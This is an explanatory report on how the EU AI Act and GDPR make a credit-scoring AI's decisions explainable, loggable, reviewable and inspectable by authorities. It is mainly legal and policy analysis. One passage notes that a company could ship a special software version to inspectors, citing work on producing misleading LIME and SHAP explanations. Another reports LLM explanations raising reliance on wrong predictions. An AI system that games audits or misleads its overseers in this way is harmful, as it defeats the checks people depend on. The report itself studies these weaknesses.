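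The likely cause was information overload. People studying the formula seem to have overlooked how odd the apartment was. When the researchers added an on-screen note pointing out the unusual layout, the difference between the groups almost disappeared. In another experiment, participants made their own estimate before they saw the model, and those who could see the formula then corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) cites other research in which people relied less on bad advice if they had to commit to a judgement first.

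A lender could copy both measures by having its software flag unusual applications and having officers form an opinion before they see the score, though the second would take longer. The participants in the experiments were members of the public working online for a few dollars, so trained loan officers might behave differently. The experiments suggest that readability alone will not make an overseer vigilant, but they don't undermine Rudin's main argument that people can check a readable model's calculation.

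### Explanations that make wrong advice convincing

A system can also remain a black box but show an explanation beside each score. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this improves decisions. Its 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone, so that participants could not do well by always following its advice or always ignoring it.

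On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's recommendation and its level of confidence were right 89 per cent of the time. Those who also saw an explanation, which highlighted the words LIME had identified as influential, were right 88 per cent of the time, and the difference was not significant.

The average combines opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's answer helped people when the answer was right and harmed them when it was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, possibly because most people could spot the AI's mistakes without help. Even explanations that one of the researchers wrote by hand brought no significant improvement.

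*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a similar result for explanations written by language models. The explanations made people rely more on an AI's predictions, but much of the increase came from cases in which the prediction was wrong, and people's accuracy barely changed. A loan officer who sees a fluent paragraph beside each score might similarly become more confident without making better decisions.

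People can also trust a system too little. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that participants overrode an AI's advice in 30.5 per cent of trials. They overrode correct advice in 20.8 per cent of all trials, so about two in three overrides were mistakes. Participants responded appropriately in 61.8 per cent of trials when they saw only the overall advice, and in 66.9 per cent when they also saw an explanation and separate advice for each type of input. They did better because they followed the advice more often and it was usually right, not because they had become better at telling good advice from bad. A lender therefore cannot judge its officers' oversight by how often they override the system.

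### Whether anyone reads the instructions

In these experiments, the information was on the screen when people made their decisions. Instructions for use are a separate document, which a loan officer may read once during training or never. Since Article 13 does not apply yet, researchers cannot study officers who work with such instructions, and the evidence from other settings is limited.

*The Transparency Trap* (2026) concludes that disclaimers about AI are ineffective even with well-educated readers. However, the study had only 52 respondents, who rated their own trust, and it did not measure whether they had read the disclaimer. They may have ignored it, or read it without changing how much they trusted the AI. A lender would need to know which, because a warning that people ignore should be more prominent, while one that they read without effect should be replaced with a different kind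 of warning.

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* notes that the accuracy people observe while using a system often influences them more than the accuracy they have read about. This is a particular problem in lending, because a loan officer eventually sees which approvals were wrong but not which refusals were. The officer can learn from experience that the system is too lenient, but depends on the written figures to learn about wrongful refusals.

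The format of a document affects how well people use it. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) compared a short card about an AI system with a longer report, surveying 65 developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public. Format made the most significant difference to the quality of their work. Participants liked the card because they could quickly find the main risks and benefits, although some thought it too simple for complex decisions. The software company could put the accuracy warnings on one page, followed by the rest of the instructions.

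Readers also need help interpreting the numbers. *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels* reports that one participant would probably not trust a health technology with an accuracy below 75 per cent. By that rule, the loan system would pass with its overall accuracy of 92 per cent but fail with its 74 per cent for the self-employed. Other participants asked a better question, which was what a false positive or a false negative would lead to.

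Clinicians can misuse a system when they don't know what it is for. *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* recounts a case in which a tool designed to estimate the risk of cancer returning or spreading was used to guide the choice of initial treatment. A statement of intended purpose should prevent such mistakes, if clinicians see it and have time to read it. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI* describes a shortage of time, structured training and relevant information from manufacturers, and finds that model cards are not yet widely used. It suggests compulsory documentation similar to the leaflet that comes with medicines. Article 13 will require something similar, but clinicians will still need time to read it.

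### Is human review worth keeping?

Some financial regulators now doubt that a person should be involved in every decision. In *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, Alexander (2026) reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, consider overall accountability more important. For the lender, this could mean holding a senior manager responsible for the error rates in each group, whether or not an officer has looked at every application. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a similar warning that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea".

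Older research supports these doubts. Bansal and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments in which the AI was more accurate than people, including one on loan defaults. In each experiment, people using the AI did worse than the AI alone.

Human review can also introduce unfairness. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) considers a lender who sees a yellow flag whenever a model's prediction about an applicant is uncertain. If the lender accepts an uncertain refusal without thinking, the flag has had no effect. The paper's greater concern is the opposite case, in which the model rates an applicant as low risk but with low confidence, and the lender refuses her anyway. The lender may have information that the model lacks, but may also be prejudiced or dislike uncertainty. A warning about short credit histories could harm applicants in the same way if loan officers took it as a reason to refuse.

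Many in finance still want to keep people involved. Bowie (2026), in *AI assistants for human overseers?*, reported in October that speakers at a Bloomberg event had stressed this, though he wondered how long it would last. The best experimental evidence for it is that people and the AI together achieved 89 per cent on the beer reviews. They tended to make different mistakes, so each could correct some of the other's. A loan officer can also correct some of a model's mistakes when he has information that it lacks, such as a self-employed applicant's accounts. If he has only the application and the score, he is less likely to improve on a model that is much more accurate than he is.

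Laux and Ruschemeier offer a reason that does not depend on accuracy. The Act may accept some human error so that humans keep making the decisions. They add that these errors can do serious harm, because needless overrides hurt the deployer and mistakes may violate the rights of the people concerned.

A lender could have officers review only the applications near the limit and those from groups that the instructions identify as problematic. It could also check some of the officers' work. The lender should ask for written reasons when an officer overrides an approval, because it won't find out whether the applicant would have repaid, as it does when an officer overrides a refusal and grants the loan.

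## How one contested decision is reconstructed and explained

If the refused applicant complains, the lender has to find out what happened to her particular application. Its main source is the system's log, since neither the technical documentation nor the instructions for use mention her.

### What the log must contain

*Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires every high-risk system to be able to keep a log throughout its life. The log must capture events that help people notice when the system becomes risky or changes substantially, and that help the provider and the deployer monitor it. These purposes do not include answering a complaint. A log of error messages, updates and weekly average scores could arguably meet the requirement without containing anything about the applicant.

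The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For credit scoring, the software company has to work out which events are relevant.

Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for as long as suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to Osborne Clarke's edition of Articles 19 and 26. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change this minimum. Regulated financial institutions keep the logs as part of the records that financial services law requires, so a bank may have to keep them for much longer.

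Suppose the software company puts its system on sale in January 2028, and a lender that is not a regulated institution refuses the applicant on 4 December that year. The lender might be free to delete her entry in June 2029, but the company must keep the technical documentation until January 2038. If she first suspects discrimination in 2030, an authority could still learn from the documentation how the system worked in general, but might not be able to find out what it did with her application.

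### What a replay takes

A complete log lets someone replay the decision by running the same application through the same system. This requires:

- the inputs as they reached the model;
- the exact version of the model;
- the settings, such as the lender's limit of 10 per cent;
- any random choices the software made;
- what the loan officer did, and when.

The application form alone is not enough to reconstruct the model's inputs. If the applicant left her income blank, the software filled in the average income, and the model scored her on that figure.

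A credit-scoring network normally gives the same application the same score, but a language model usually picks each word at random, favouring more probable words. If it has a 70 per cent chance of answering "refuse", it will approve the loan in about three replays out of ten. The log must also include the seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices, for a replay to reproduce the original answer.

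Many companies do not record enough to replay a decision. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, a November 2026 article by Piernot and Ana Jankov, notes that businesses that connect to an AI service often log inputs and outputs but leave out the model version, the settings, the thresholds and any later processing that shaped the result. The supplier may also have updated the model since the decision, so a system tested in spring may behave differently in autumn.

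An exact replay confirms that this version of the model gives the applicant's inputs a score of 12 per cent, which helps to rule out a clerical error or a score altered by hand. It does not show why the applicant got that score, because the computer has only repeated the calculation that nobody could follow the first time. A replay becomes more informative when someone changes an input and runs the model again.

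### From complaint to answer

Suppose the applicant complains in February 2029. The software company retrained the model in January, so version 2.4 has replaced version 2.3, which scored her. The lender's log contains the 30 facts about her, the version number, the score, the limit and the name of the loan officer, who confirmed the refusal nine seconds after the score appeared. One of the facts is a missed payment in 2027. The lender got this record from a credit reference agency, a company that collects records of people's debts. The applicant says she has never missed a payment.

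The lender asks the software company to load the old version and run her application again, with these results:

| Run | Version | Missed payments | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact replay | 2.3 | 1 | 12% | refuse |
| Without the disputed payment | 2.3 | 0 | 8% | accept |
| Original facts, new version | 2.4 | 1 | 9.5% | accept |

The exact replay confirms the log. The second run shows that the disputed payment was decisive, so if the agency's record is wrong, the lender should approve the loan under its own rule. Nobody has to understand the network to reach this conclusion. The result from version 2.4 is weaker evidence. It suggests that her case was close, but doesn't show which version assessed her correctly. If the software company had deleted version 2.3, only the version 2.4 run would be available, and it would not reproduce the refusal.

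The technical documentation explains what the log entries mean. It might define a missed payment as any bill more than 30 days late, even if the customer was disputing it. The agency's record would then be correct, but the applicant could still object to the choice of definition. The documentation could also reveal that the system is much less accurate for self-employed people. But neither she nor the lender has a right under the AI Act to read the documentation, so the lender would have to find such facts in the instructions or ask the software company.

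An officer could hardly have weighed 30 facts in nine seconds, so the lender would find it hard to argue that he made the decision himself.

Freiesleben and colleagues provide definitions that help to separate what the lender can now check from what it cannot. Let x be the true facts about the applicant, p(x) the true probability that someone with those facts defaults, and τ the lender's limit. On the evidence, the lender should refuse her if:

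p(x) > τ

But the lender has only the facts on file, x̃, and the model's estimate of the probability, p̂. It therefore refuses her if:

p̂(x̃) > τ

The decision can be wrong because the facts on file are wrong or because the model's estimate of the probability is wrong. The log makes factual errors fairly easy to find, since the applicant can read the 30 facts and dispute them. It does little to expose errors in the estimate. If she really did miss the payment, the lender can tell her that it raised her score by 4 percentage points, but not whether 4 points was reasonable for someone in her position.

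A refusal can also be wrong in a stronger sense, if the applicant would have repaid. Nobody can tell from the log whether she would have, because she never got the loan.

### Evidence in three places

No organisation could have answered the complaint alone. The lender had the log and knew its own limit, the software company had the old version and the documentation, and only the agency could trace the missed payment to the business that reported it. Piernot warns that the organisation with the legal duty to explain a decision often does not hold the evidence needed to do so. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, an article about credit scoring, Górski (2026) adds that the companies involved may not know how the system works beyond their own part, because of technical problems, poor communication or trade secrecy.

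The gaps can compound if the agency supplies its own credit score instead of a list of payments, and the software company's model uses that score as an input. A replay would show how much the score mattered to the refusal, but the score itself would be a second black box, because neither the lender nor the software company could examine how the agency calculated it.

The AI Act fills part of this gap. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. That agreement isn't designed to help the lender answer a customer. The lender must also keep only the logs under its control, and it may not control any if the software runs on the software company's servers. A careful lender would therefore use its contract to require the company to provide a copy of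 each log entry, keep old versions, and replay decisions on request.

The lender should do this before the first complaint. Article 27 already requires deployers of credit-scoring systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. The assessment must cover what they will do if a risk materialises and how people can complain.

### What data protection law gives her

The applicant's main rights come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 15 lets her see the personal data a company holds about her. She can then find the missed payment and have it corrected if it is wrong. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, and about their significance and consequences.

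Article 22 covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the automatic refusal of an online loan. When such a decision is allowed because a contract requires it or the person has consented, it lets the person give their view, contest the result and ask for a human to step in.

A company might try to avoid these duties by splitting the decision, so that an agency only calculates a score and a lender only applies it. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, largely prevented this in the 2023 SCHUFA case, named after a German credit agency. As Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains, the court held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to enter a contract. The agency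 then has to explain the score.

### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

The leading case on what a company must explain about an automated decision is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that a trade secret meant it did not have to tell her more.

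The agency lost in 2019. It had sent CK a score and stated that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", which did not enable her to understand how it had calculated the score. The score was also puzzling because it suggested very good credit standing, while the operator had learned that she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, still decided that the agency had done enough, and CK challenged that decision in the Administrative Court in Vienna.

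The Vienna court appointed an expert, who concluded that the agency should disclose:

- CK's personal data used in the calculation;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted her to have a list of the scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule during the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The court then asked the CJEU what the GDPR required.

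The CJEU ruled on 27 February 2025 that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process works and of the result. The court reasoned mainly that people cannot effectively contest a decision unless they understand the reasons for it. The company must therefore explain the procedure and principles that it "actually applied" to their data. Under Article 12 of the GDPR, the explanation must also be concise and easy to understand.

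A company therefore does not satisfy the duty by handing over a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The complexity of its system does not relieve it of the duty. For a credit profile, the CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. If the Vienna court confirmed that the score sent to CK differed from the assessment that led to the refusal, the agency also had to explain why.

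The court rejected the formula as an explanation, but the expert had wanted it partly so that CK could check whether the agency was telling the truth. With the formula and her own values, she could have recalculated her score or hired someone to do so. Checking a plain-language sentence is much harder, though it is much easier to understand than the formula. The formula for the lender's neural network would be useless as an explanation because it consists mostly of parameters, but a skilled person could still use it to reproduce the decision.

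### When the company claims a trade secret

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if doing so would reveal a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that believes the requested information contains trade secrets, or other people's personal data, must give it to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court then weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see.

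The company can still keep a secret from the applicant, but it cannot decide alone that secrecy justifies giving her no explanation. The authority might tell her that the missed payment raised her score by 4 points while withholding the parameters. It could also check the company's plain explanation against the protected material, which would partly make up for her inability to do so herself.

American courts were more tolerant of secrecy in the case of Eric Loomis. A Wisconsin court sentenced him after seeing his score from COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. According to Górski, the courts accepted that the formula was proprietary and that nobody could explain the score, because the sentence had a separate rationale.

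The European procedure has a weakness when several companies hold the evidence. Its obligations fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the personal data. Here that would be the lender, which may never have had the model's parameters. The GDPR lets data protection authorities demand information from controllers and from processors, which handle data on a controller's behalf. A company that only sold the software and never handles applicants' data may be neither, so the authority might have to get the missing material another way.

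### Article 86 and the new consumer credit rules

The AI Act adds its own right to an explanation. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can demand one from the deployer if:

- the deployer based its decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure;
- the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her;
- she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights;
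- no other EU or national law creates an exception;
- EU law does not already give her this right elsewhere.

The deployer must then explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated, so it can cover a refusal that a loan officer properly considered. The lender must also tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system, since people who do not know this are unlikely to ask for an explanation.

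The last condition may exclude most refused borrowers. Górski argues that Article 86 does not apply to consumer credit scoring, because Article 18(8) of the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive already provides a right to an explanation. The directive's rules have applied since 20 November 2026, according to *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post. If a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for human intervention, a review of the decision, and a clear explanation of the logic, risks and effects of the processing.

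This is better for the applicant than the GDPR, because automated processing need only be part of the assessment. The directive also requires lenders to use relevant and accurate information about a consumer's finances, which gives her another ground to challenge a mistaken record. But Article 86 is excluded only "to the extent" that another law provides the same right, so it might still apply where the directive does not, for instance to a self-employed woman who borrows for her business and is therefore not a consumer.

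It is also unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* states that the 2026 amendment postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 86 is in the ninth chapter, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the amendment does not change the dates of obligations it does not address. On that basis, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. However, the rules that make a system high-risk are among those postponed to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, so a lender could argue that no credit-scoring system is legally high-risk yet. Unlike the GDPR, the Act also generally exempts older systems until their design changes significantly, so the right might not cover a system that went on the market before that date.

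### Can an empty explanation satisfy the law?

On a generous reading, these laws guarantee the applicant an explanation she can use. The CJEU ruled that the explanation must enable her "to understand and challenge the automated decision", according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for Article 86, calls for the same standard under the AI Act. On this reading, an explanation that leaves her unable to object would break the law, however complicated the model.

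Sceptics expect much less. Górski calls the likely result a "regulatory fiction", in which companies formally comply but the explanation has no substantive effect. He reports that national courts have often let companies name only the categories of data, the main factors and the role of automation. A Dutch appeal court, for example, required only the overall weights of the factors across all cases. These can mislead an individual, since income might carry half the weight on average while credit history decided her case.

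Those rulings came before the CJEU's judgment and fit poorly with it, because the CJEU requires an explanation of the result as well as the process. A lender that lists only the types of data it considers would now be taking a legal risk. Formal compliance with Article 86 is easier. The lender could write that software estimated the applicant's risk at 12 per cent and that the lender refuses everyone above 10 per cent. This describes the system's role and arguably the main elements of the decision, but it doesn't tell her why her risk was estimated at 12 per cent. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, also expresses doubt that Article 86 will add much to the GDPR in practice.

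The CJEU's suggestion is better, but it does not fully serve its intended purpose. The lender might write that the score would have been 8 per cent without the missed payment. This gives the applicant everything she needs to contest the refusal if the record is wrong. If the record is accurate, she learns how to get a loan next time, but not whether this refusal was mistaken. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish these two aims. Advice on how to obtain a different decision assumes that the present one is correct, whereas contesting it requires evidence of an error, such as equally good models that disagree about her. They argue that EU law already gives people some rights to such evidence. But a lender that has never trained a second model would have none to give her.

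The generous reading is therefore sound for errors in the data but doubtful for errors in the model. A lender can follow the CJEU's suggestion with a clear, truthful letter and still leave the applicant unable to tell whether the network's assessment of her was wrong.

Górski proposes requiring a justification instead of a technical explanation. He thinks a lender should not be able to simply cite a score, just as a judge who relies on an expert witness cannot simply write that the expert has decided. The lender should set out the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual rules, and an argument that leads from them to the refusal. The applicant could then challenge that argument without knowing anything about neural networks. If the lender could not find a convincing argument, it would have good reason to change its decision.

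A lender can invent plausible reasons for a refusal that was based on the score. It might cite the applicant's short time in her job, even though this barely affected the score. The justification is more reliable if the lender has to keep it with the log, because someone with access to the old version of the model can then increase her time in the job, rerun the application and see whether the score changes.

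## How authorities check the documentation

The refused applicant has no right to read the technical documentation, so it can help her only if an authority checks whether it is accurate. For a credit-scoring system, the Act does not require the provider to send the documentation to anyone before the first sale. The provider keeps it on file until an authority asks for it, and by then the only people who have checked it may be the provider's own staff.

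### Who checks a system before sale

Every high-risk system needs a conformity assessment, which Osborne Clarke's edition of the Act defines as the process of demonstrating whether the system meets the Act's requirements. For loan scoring, the provider does this alone. The European Commission's *Article 43* prescribes a procedure called internal control for every area in Annex III except biometrics. Under Annex VI, the provider has to:

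1. check that its quality management system, the written procedures by which it designs, tests and monitors its products, meets the Act's rules;
2. examine the technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements;
3. check that the way it developed the system, and its plan for monitoring the system after sale, match the documentation.

The company then signs a declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for the system's compliance. In the loan example, the second step means an employee must decide whether 74 per cent accuracy for self-employed applicants is good enough. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure, and nobody outside the company has to agree with that decision before the first lender installs the software.

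Other systems follow different routes:

| System | Who carries out the assessment |
|---|---|
| Credit scoring, recruitment and all other non-biometric uses in Annex III | The provider |
| Biometric systems whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Other biometric systems | A notified body |
| Products in Annex I, such as medical devices | Whoever assesses the product under its own law |

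If a biometric system that needs an outside assessment is intended for the police, immigration or asylum authorities, or an EU institution, a market surveillance authority does the assessment instead of a notified body.

Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission can issue when standards are missing. Without them, a company selling face-recognition software could not yet choose internal control, because most of the standards it would have to apply do not exist.

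Some product laws let manufacturers skip an outside check if they have followed harmonised standards. The European Union's 2026 amendment to the AI Act confirms that manufacturers keep this option when they add AI to a product, but only if they have also followed standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Notified bodies that already assess such products may assess the AI under certain conditions, but must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028.

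A notified body examines a provider much more closely than the Act requires the provider to examine itself. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, it reviews both the quality management system and the technical documentation. It can ask for more tests, or run its own if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. As a last resort, it can demand access to the trained model, including its parameters. But the provider chooses and pays the notified body, so the notified body has a conflict of interest too.

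According to the Act's preamble, notified bodies have a narrow role at first because professional certifiers have mainly worked on product safety, where the risks are different. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to credit scoring and the other areas, but it must first consider how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

A system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. VDE, a German technology association, notes an exception for changes that the provider has determined and documented in advance. If the software company had included its yearly retraining in the original assessment, version 2.4 might not need a new one, as long as its performance stayed within the limits the company had set.

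### When a provider decides that its system is not high-risk

A provider avoids the assessment if it can rely on the exception for Annex III systems that pose no significant risk. For example, a company selling lenders a program that only copies figures from scanned loan applications into a table could argue that this is a narrow procedural task. It would still have to document that judgement, register the program before sale, and give the authorities its reasoning on request.

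The Act sets no level of detail for the reasoning. A useful record would show that the program does no profiling and explain why its mistakes could not distort a decision. That explanation might be difficult to give, because a program that misreads a monthly income of €3,200 as €2,300 could lead to someone being refused a loan.

The 2026 amendment shortened the public entry for such systems by deleting two items from Annex VIII, the list of what providers must register: a short summary of the provider's grounds and the list of countries where the system is on sale. Readers will still see which exception the provider relies on, but not why it thinks the exception applies. According to the amendment's preamble, the change is more proportionate and does not undermine protection. However, a competitor or consumer group can no longer spot a weak argument in the register and alert an authority.

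The authority can demand the provider's full assessment of whether a system is high-risk. If it disagrees with the provider's classification, it can treat the system as high-risk under Article 80, and it can fine a provider that misclassified a system to escape the rules.

### What anyone can look up

Articles 49 and 71 provide for an EU database of high-risk systems that the public can search. Before sale, the software company would have to enter, among other things:

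- its name, the product's name and the intended purpose;
- a short description of the data the system uses and its operating logic;
- the countries where the system is on sale, and whether it is still available;
- the declaration of conformity;
- the instructions for use.

The instructions are the most useful document for the applicant, because they may include the 74 per cent figure for self-employed people. She could read them without permission, but she would first have to know which product the lender used. She would not find this in the register, because only public authorities and those acting for them must register that they use a system.

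Less is public about systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control, because their entries go into a restricted section and leave out the instructions. Providers of systems for critical infrastructure register them nationally instead.

### What the provider must keep

Article 18 requires the company to keep the technical documentation for ten years, along with the records of its quality management system, the declaration of conformity and any decisions by a notified body. Member states must decide how these files remain available if the company goes bankrupt or closes.

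The list does not include the training data or old versions of the model. The company may have deleted the data, since data protection law limits how long it can keep personal information. An inspector in 2036 could therefore read that 4 per cent of the training loans went to self-employed people but have no loan records to check the figure against.

### From a request for documents to the source code

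The refused applicant can complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85 of the Act. The authority must take her complaint into account when it plans its work, but the Act does not entitle her to a ruling on her loan application.

Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, a regulated bank's financial supervisor normally oversees AI systems directly connected with the bank's financial services. A lender outside financial regulation would answer to a different authority, so two authorities could examine the same software. They can coordinate, and authorities from several countries can investigate jointly when a type of system poses a serious risk in more than one country.

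An inspector would usually begin with the documentation. The provider must give her full access to it and to the data sets used for training, validation (tuning the model during development) and testing, where she needs them for her work. She may inspect the data sets through a remote connection instead of taking a copy, which reduces the risk of a leak.

She could first repeat the company's test on its 1,000 self-employed borrowers. With the same model, data and settings, she should get 74 per cent again. This would catch an invented figure, but not a test set that the company had chosen because the model did well on it. She could therefore obtain 400 more recent loans to self-employed people from lenders and run the system on those. Suppose it gets 66 per cent of them right. The two results come from samples, so she would calculate a margin of error for the difference:

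1.96 × √(0.74 × 0.26 / 1,000 + 0.66 × 0.34 / 400) ≈ 0.054

The difference of 8 percentage points exceeds the margin of 5.4, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The company may have chosen its test loans selectively, or the economy may have changed since the test. If the economy changed, the documentation was true when the company wrote it, and the company's fault would be failing to monitor the system and update the figure.

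General EU market surveillance law also lets inspectors visit a company unannounced, or obtain a copy of its product under a cover identity and take it apart to see how it works. Article 74 allows authorities to use both powers remotely where appropriate. A company that expected an inspection could prepare a special version of its software, as Slack and colleagues did to get misleading explanations from LIME and SHAP, so a copy obtained undercover is better evidence than one the company supplies.

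Source code comes last. The inspector must give reasons for her request and meet two conditions:

- she needs the code to judge whether the system meets the requirements for high-risk systems;
- testing, auditing and checks based on the provider's data and documentation have been exhausted or have proved insufficient.

The conditions protect trade secrets, and in the loan case they may not hinder the inspector much. From the code, she could see how the software fills in a missing income or applies the lender's limit. She would learn much less about the neural network, because its behaviour depends on parameters usually stored in a separate file. Annex VII expressly gives notified bodies access to parameters as a last resort, but Article 74 does not mention parameters. An inspector might obtain them under her general power to demand technical information, although a company could dispute this.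 Even with the parameters, she could reproduce the applicant's score of 12 per cent without being able to explain it.

If the inspector finds a breach, the authority can order the company to correct it. The authority can also restrict sales of the system, take it off the market or recall it. A test that shows too many wrongful refusals of self-employed people can be reason enough for these steps, even if the authority doesn't understand the network.

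### Access for bodies that protect fundamental rights

An equality body that suspects the lender of discrimination may want the documentation too. Article 77 lets national bodies that enforce fundamental rights access it when they need it for their work. Under the original Act, they could ask the provider directly. Since the 2026 amendment, they send the request to the market surveillance authority, which must obtain any missing documents from the provider or deployer "without undue delay".

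This spares companies several separate requests, but makes the equality body dependent on an authority that may have other priorities. The European Union tried to limit this dependence by requiring the two to cooperate closely and confirming in the amendment's preamble that such bodies keep any power they have under other laws to question companies directly.

If the documents are not enough to establish whether the lender broke the law, the equality body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test. This power may be more useful than access to the documents, because a system's decisions can show discrimination that is missing from the documentation. Testers could, for example, swap the names or addresses on applications and compare the scores.

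### What the authorities must keep secret

Article 78 requires authorities and notified bodies to protect trade secrets, including source code. They may request only the information they strictly need, must store it securely, and must delete it when they no longer need it. When a police or immigration authority has developed its own high-risk system for one of the sensitive uses in Annex III, the technical documentation stays on the authority's premises, and only inspectors with suitable security clearance may see it.

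Secrecy makes it easier for a company to hand over the documentation, but it also keeps the public from judging how well the authority inspected it. If an authority examined the loan software and took no action, the public might never learn what it had checked. The 2026 amendment requires the AI Office, the part of the Commission that directly supervises certain AI systems, to publish its decisions against companies, including the companies' names and any penalties, but it adds no such duty for national authorities.

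### Fines for breaches and for false information

Article 99 sets maximum fines as either a fixed sum or a share of worldwide yearly turnover. Large companies face whichever is higher, while small and medium-sized companies face whichever is lower. The 2026 amendment extended the lower maximum to small mid-caps, the next size up.

| Breach | Maximum in the Act | Small company, turnover €20 million | Large company, turnover €2 billion |
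|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to meet a provider's duties, including documentation | €15 million or 3% | €600,000 | €60 million |
| Giving an authority false information | €7.5 million or 1% | €200,000 | €20 million |

The second row covers "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information that a company gives an authority or notified body in reply to a request. If an inspector asked for accuracy by occupation and received only the overall figure of 92 per cent, the company could be fined even though that figure was correct. A false statement that stays in the company's own files falls under the first row, because the documentation then fails to meet the Act's requirements.

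The Act's own penalty for false information is a weak deterrent for a company that already has something serious to hide. If the small company has knowingly broken the rules and admits it to an inspector, it faces a fine of €600,000. If it lies and the inspector finds out, it faces both fines, or €800,000. On these figures alone, lying is cheaper whenever the chance of discovery is below 75 per cent. In practice, the sums are maximums, and an authority must consider how far the company cooperated when it sets a fine. National law may also punish fraud.

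Member states write the detailed penalty rules, which may include warnings and other non-monetary measures. They also decide whether public authorities can be fined.

### Without standards, no agreed measure of transparency

Even with all the documents, an inspector needs a standard to judge them against. Article 13 requires a system to be "sufficiently transparent" but doesn't define how much transparency is sufficient. An authority in one country might accept an explanation of what the score means, while an authority in another might expect reasons for every score. A company selling in both could not know in advance which view would prevail.

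Harmonised standards should settle such questions. Once the EU's Official Journal has listed a standard, systems that follow it are presumed to comply, and an authority that finds the standard too lax has to rebut that presumption.

According to the European Parliament's research service, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 from CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, with a deadline of April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, while the others were still in development. It covers matters such as who in a company approves a test, so it does not settle how much a loan officer must be able to learn about a score.

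The draft European standard prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight, but outsiders cannot easily find out what it will require. In December 2025, ETUC, Europe's trade union confederation, told readers of its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) that all ongoing standards projects were confidential and referred them to their national standards organisations for details.

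In July 2025 a non-governmental organisation complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. It argued that the Commission was doing too little to make private organisations' work on AI standards transparent, inclusive and accountable. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) summarises the decision of 25 November 2026, which found no maladministration. The Ombudsman found that the Commission had taken steps to hold the standards organisations accountable, was working to involve civil society more, and would approve standards only after a substantive review. However, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho encouraged the Commission to press the organisations to be more open, and made several suggestions.

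The decision clears the Commission of wrongdoing, but the problem remains for people whom the standards will affect. Whoever writes the transparency standard will largely determine how much explanation is enough. If the standard accepted a coloured warning on the loan officer's screen, an authority that wanted more would have to argue against the presumption. Consumer groups have the best chance of preventing this while the text is still a draft.

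### Providers write their own evidence

A company that writes, assesses and stores the evidence about its own product has little reason to include anything damaging. The software company could, without lying, leave out the comparison by occupation, or judge 74 per cent to be appropriate and record a plausible reason.

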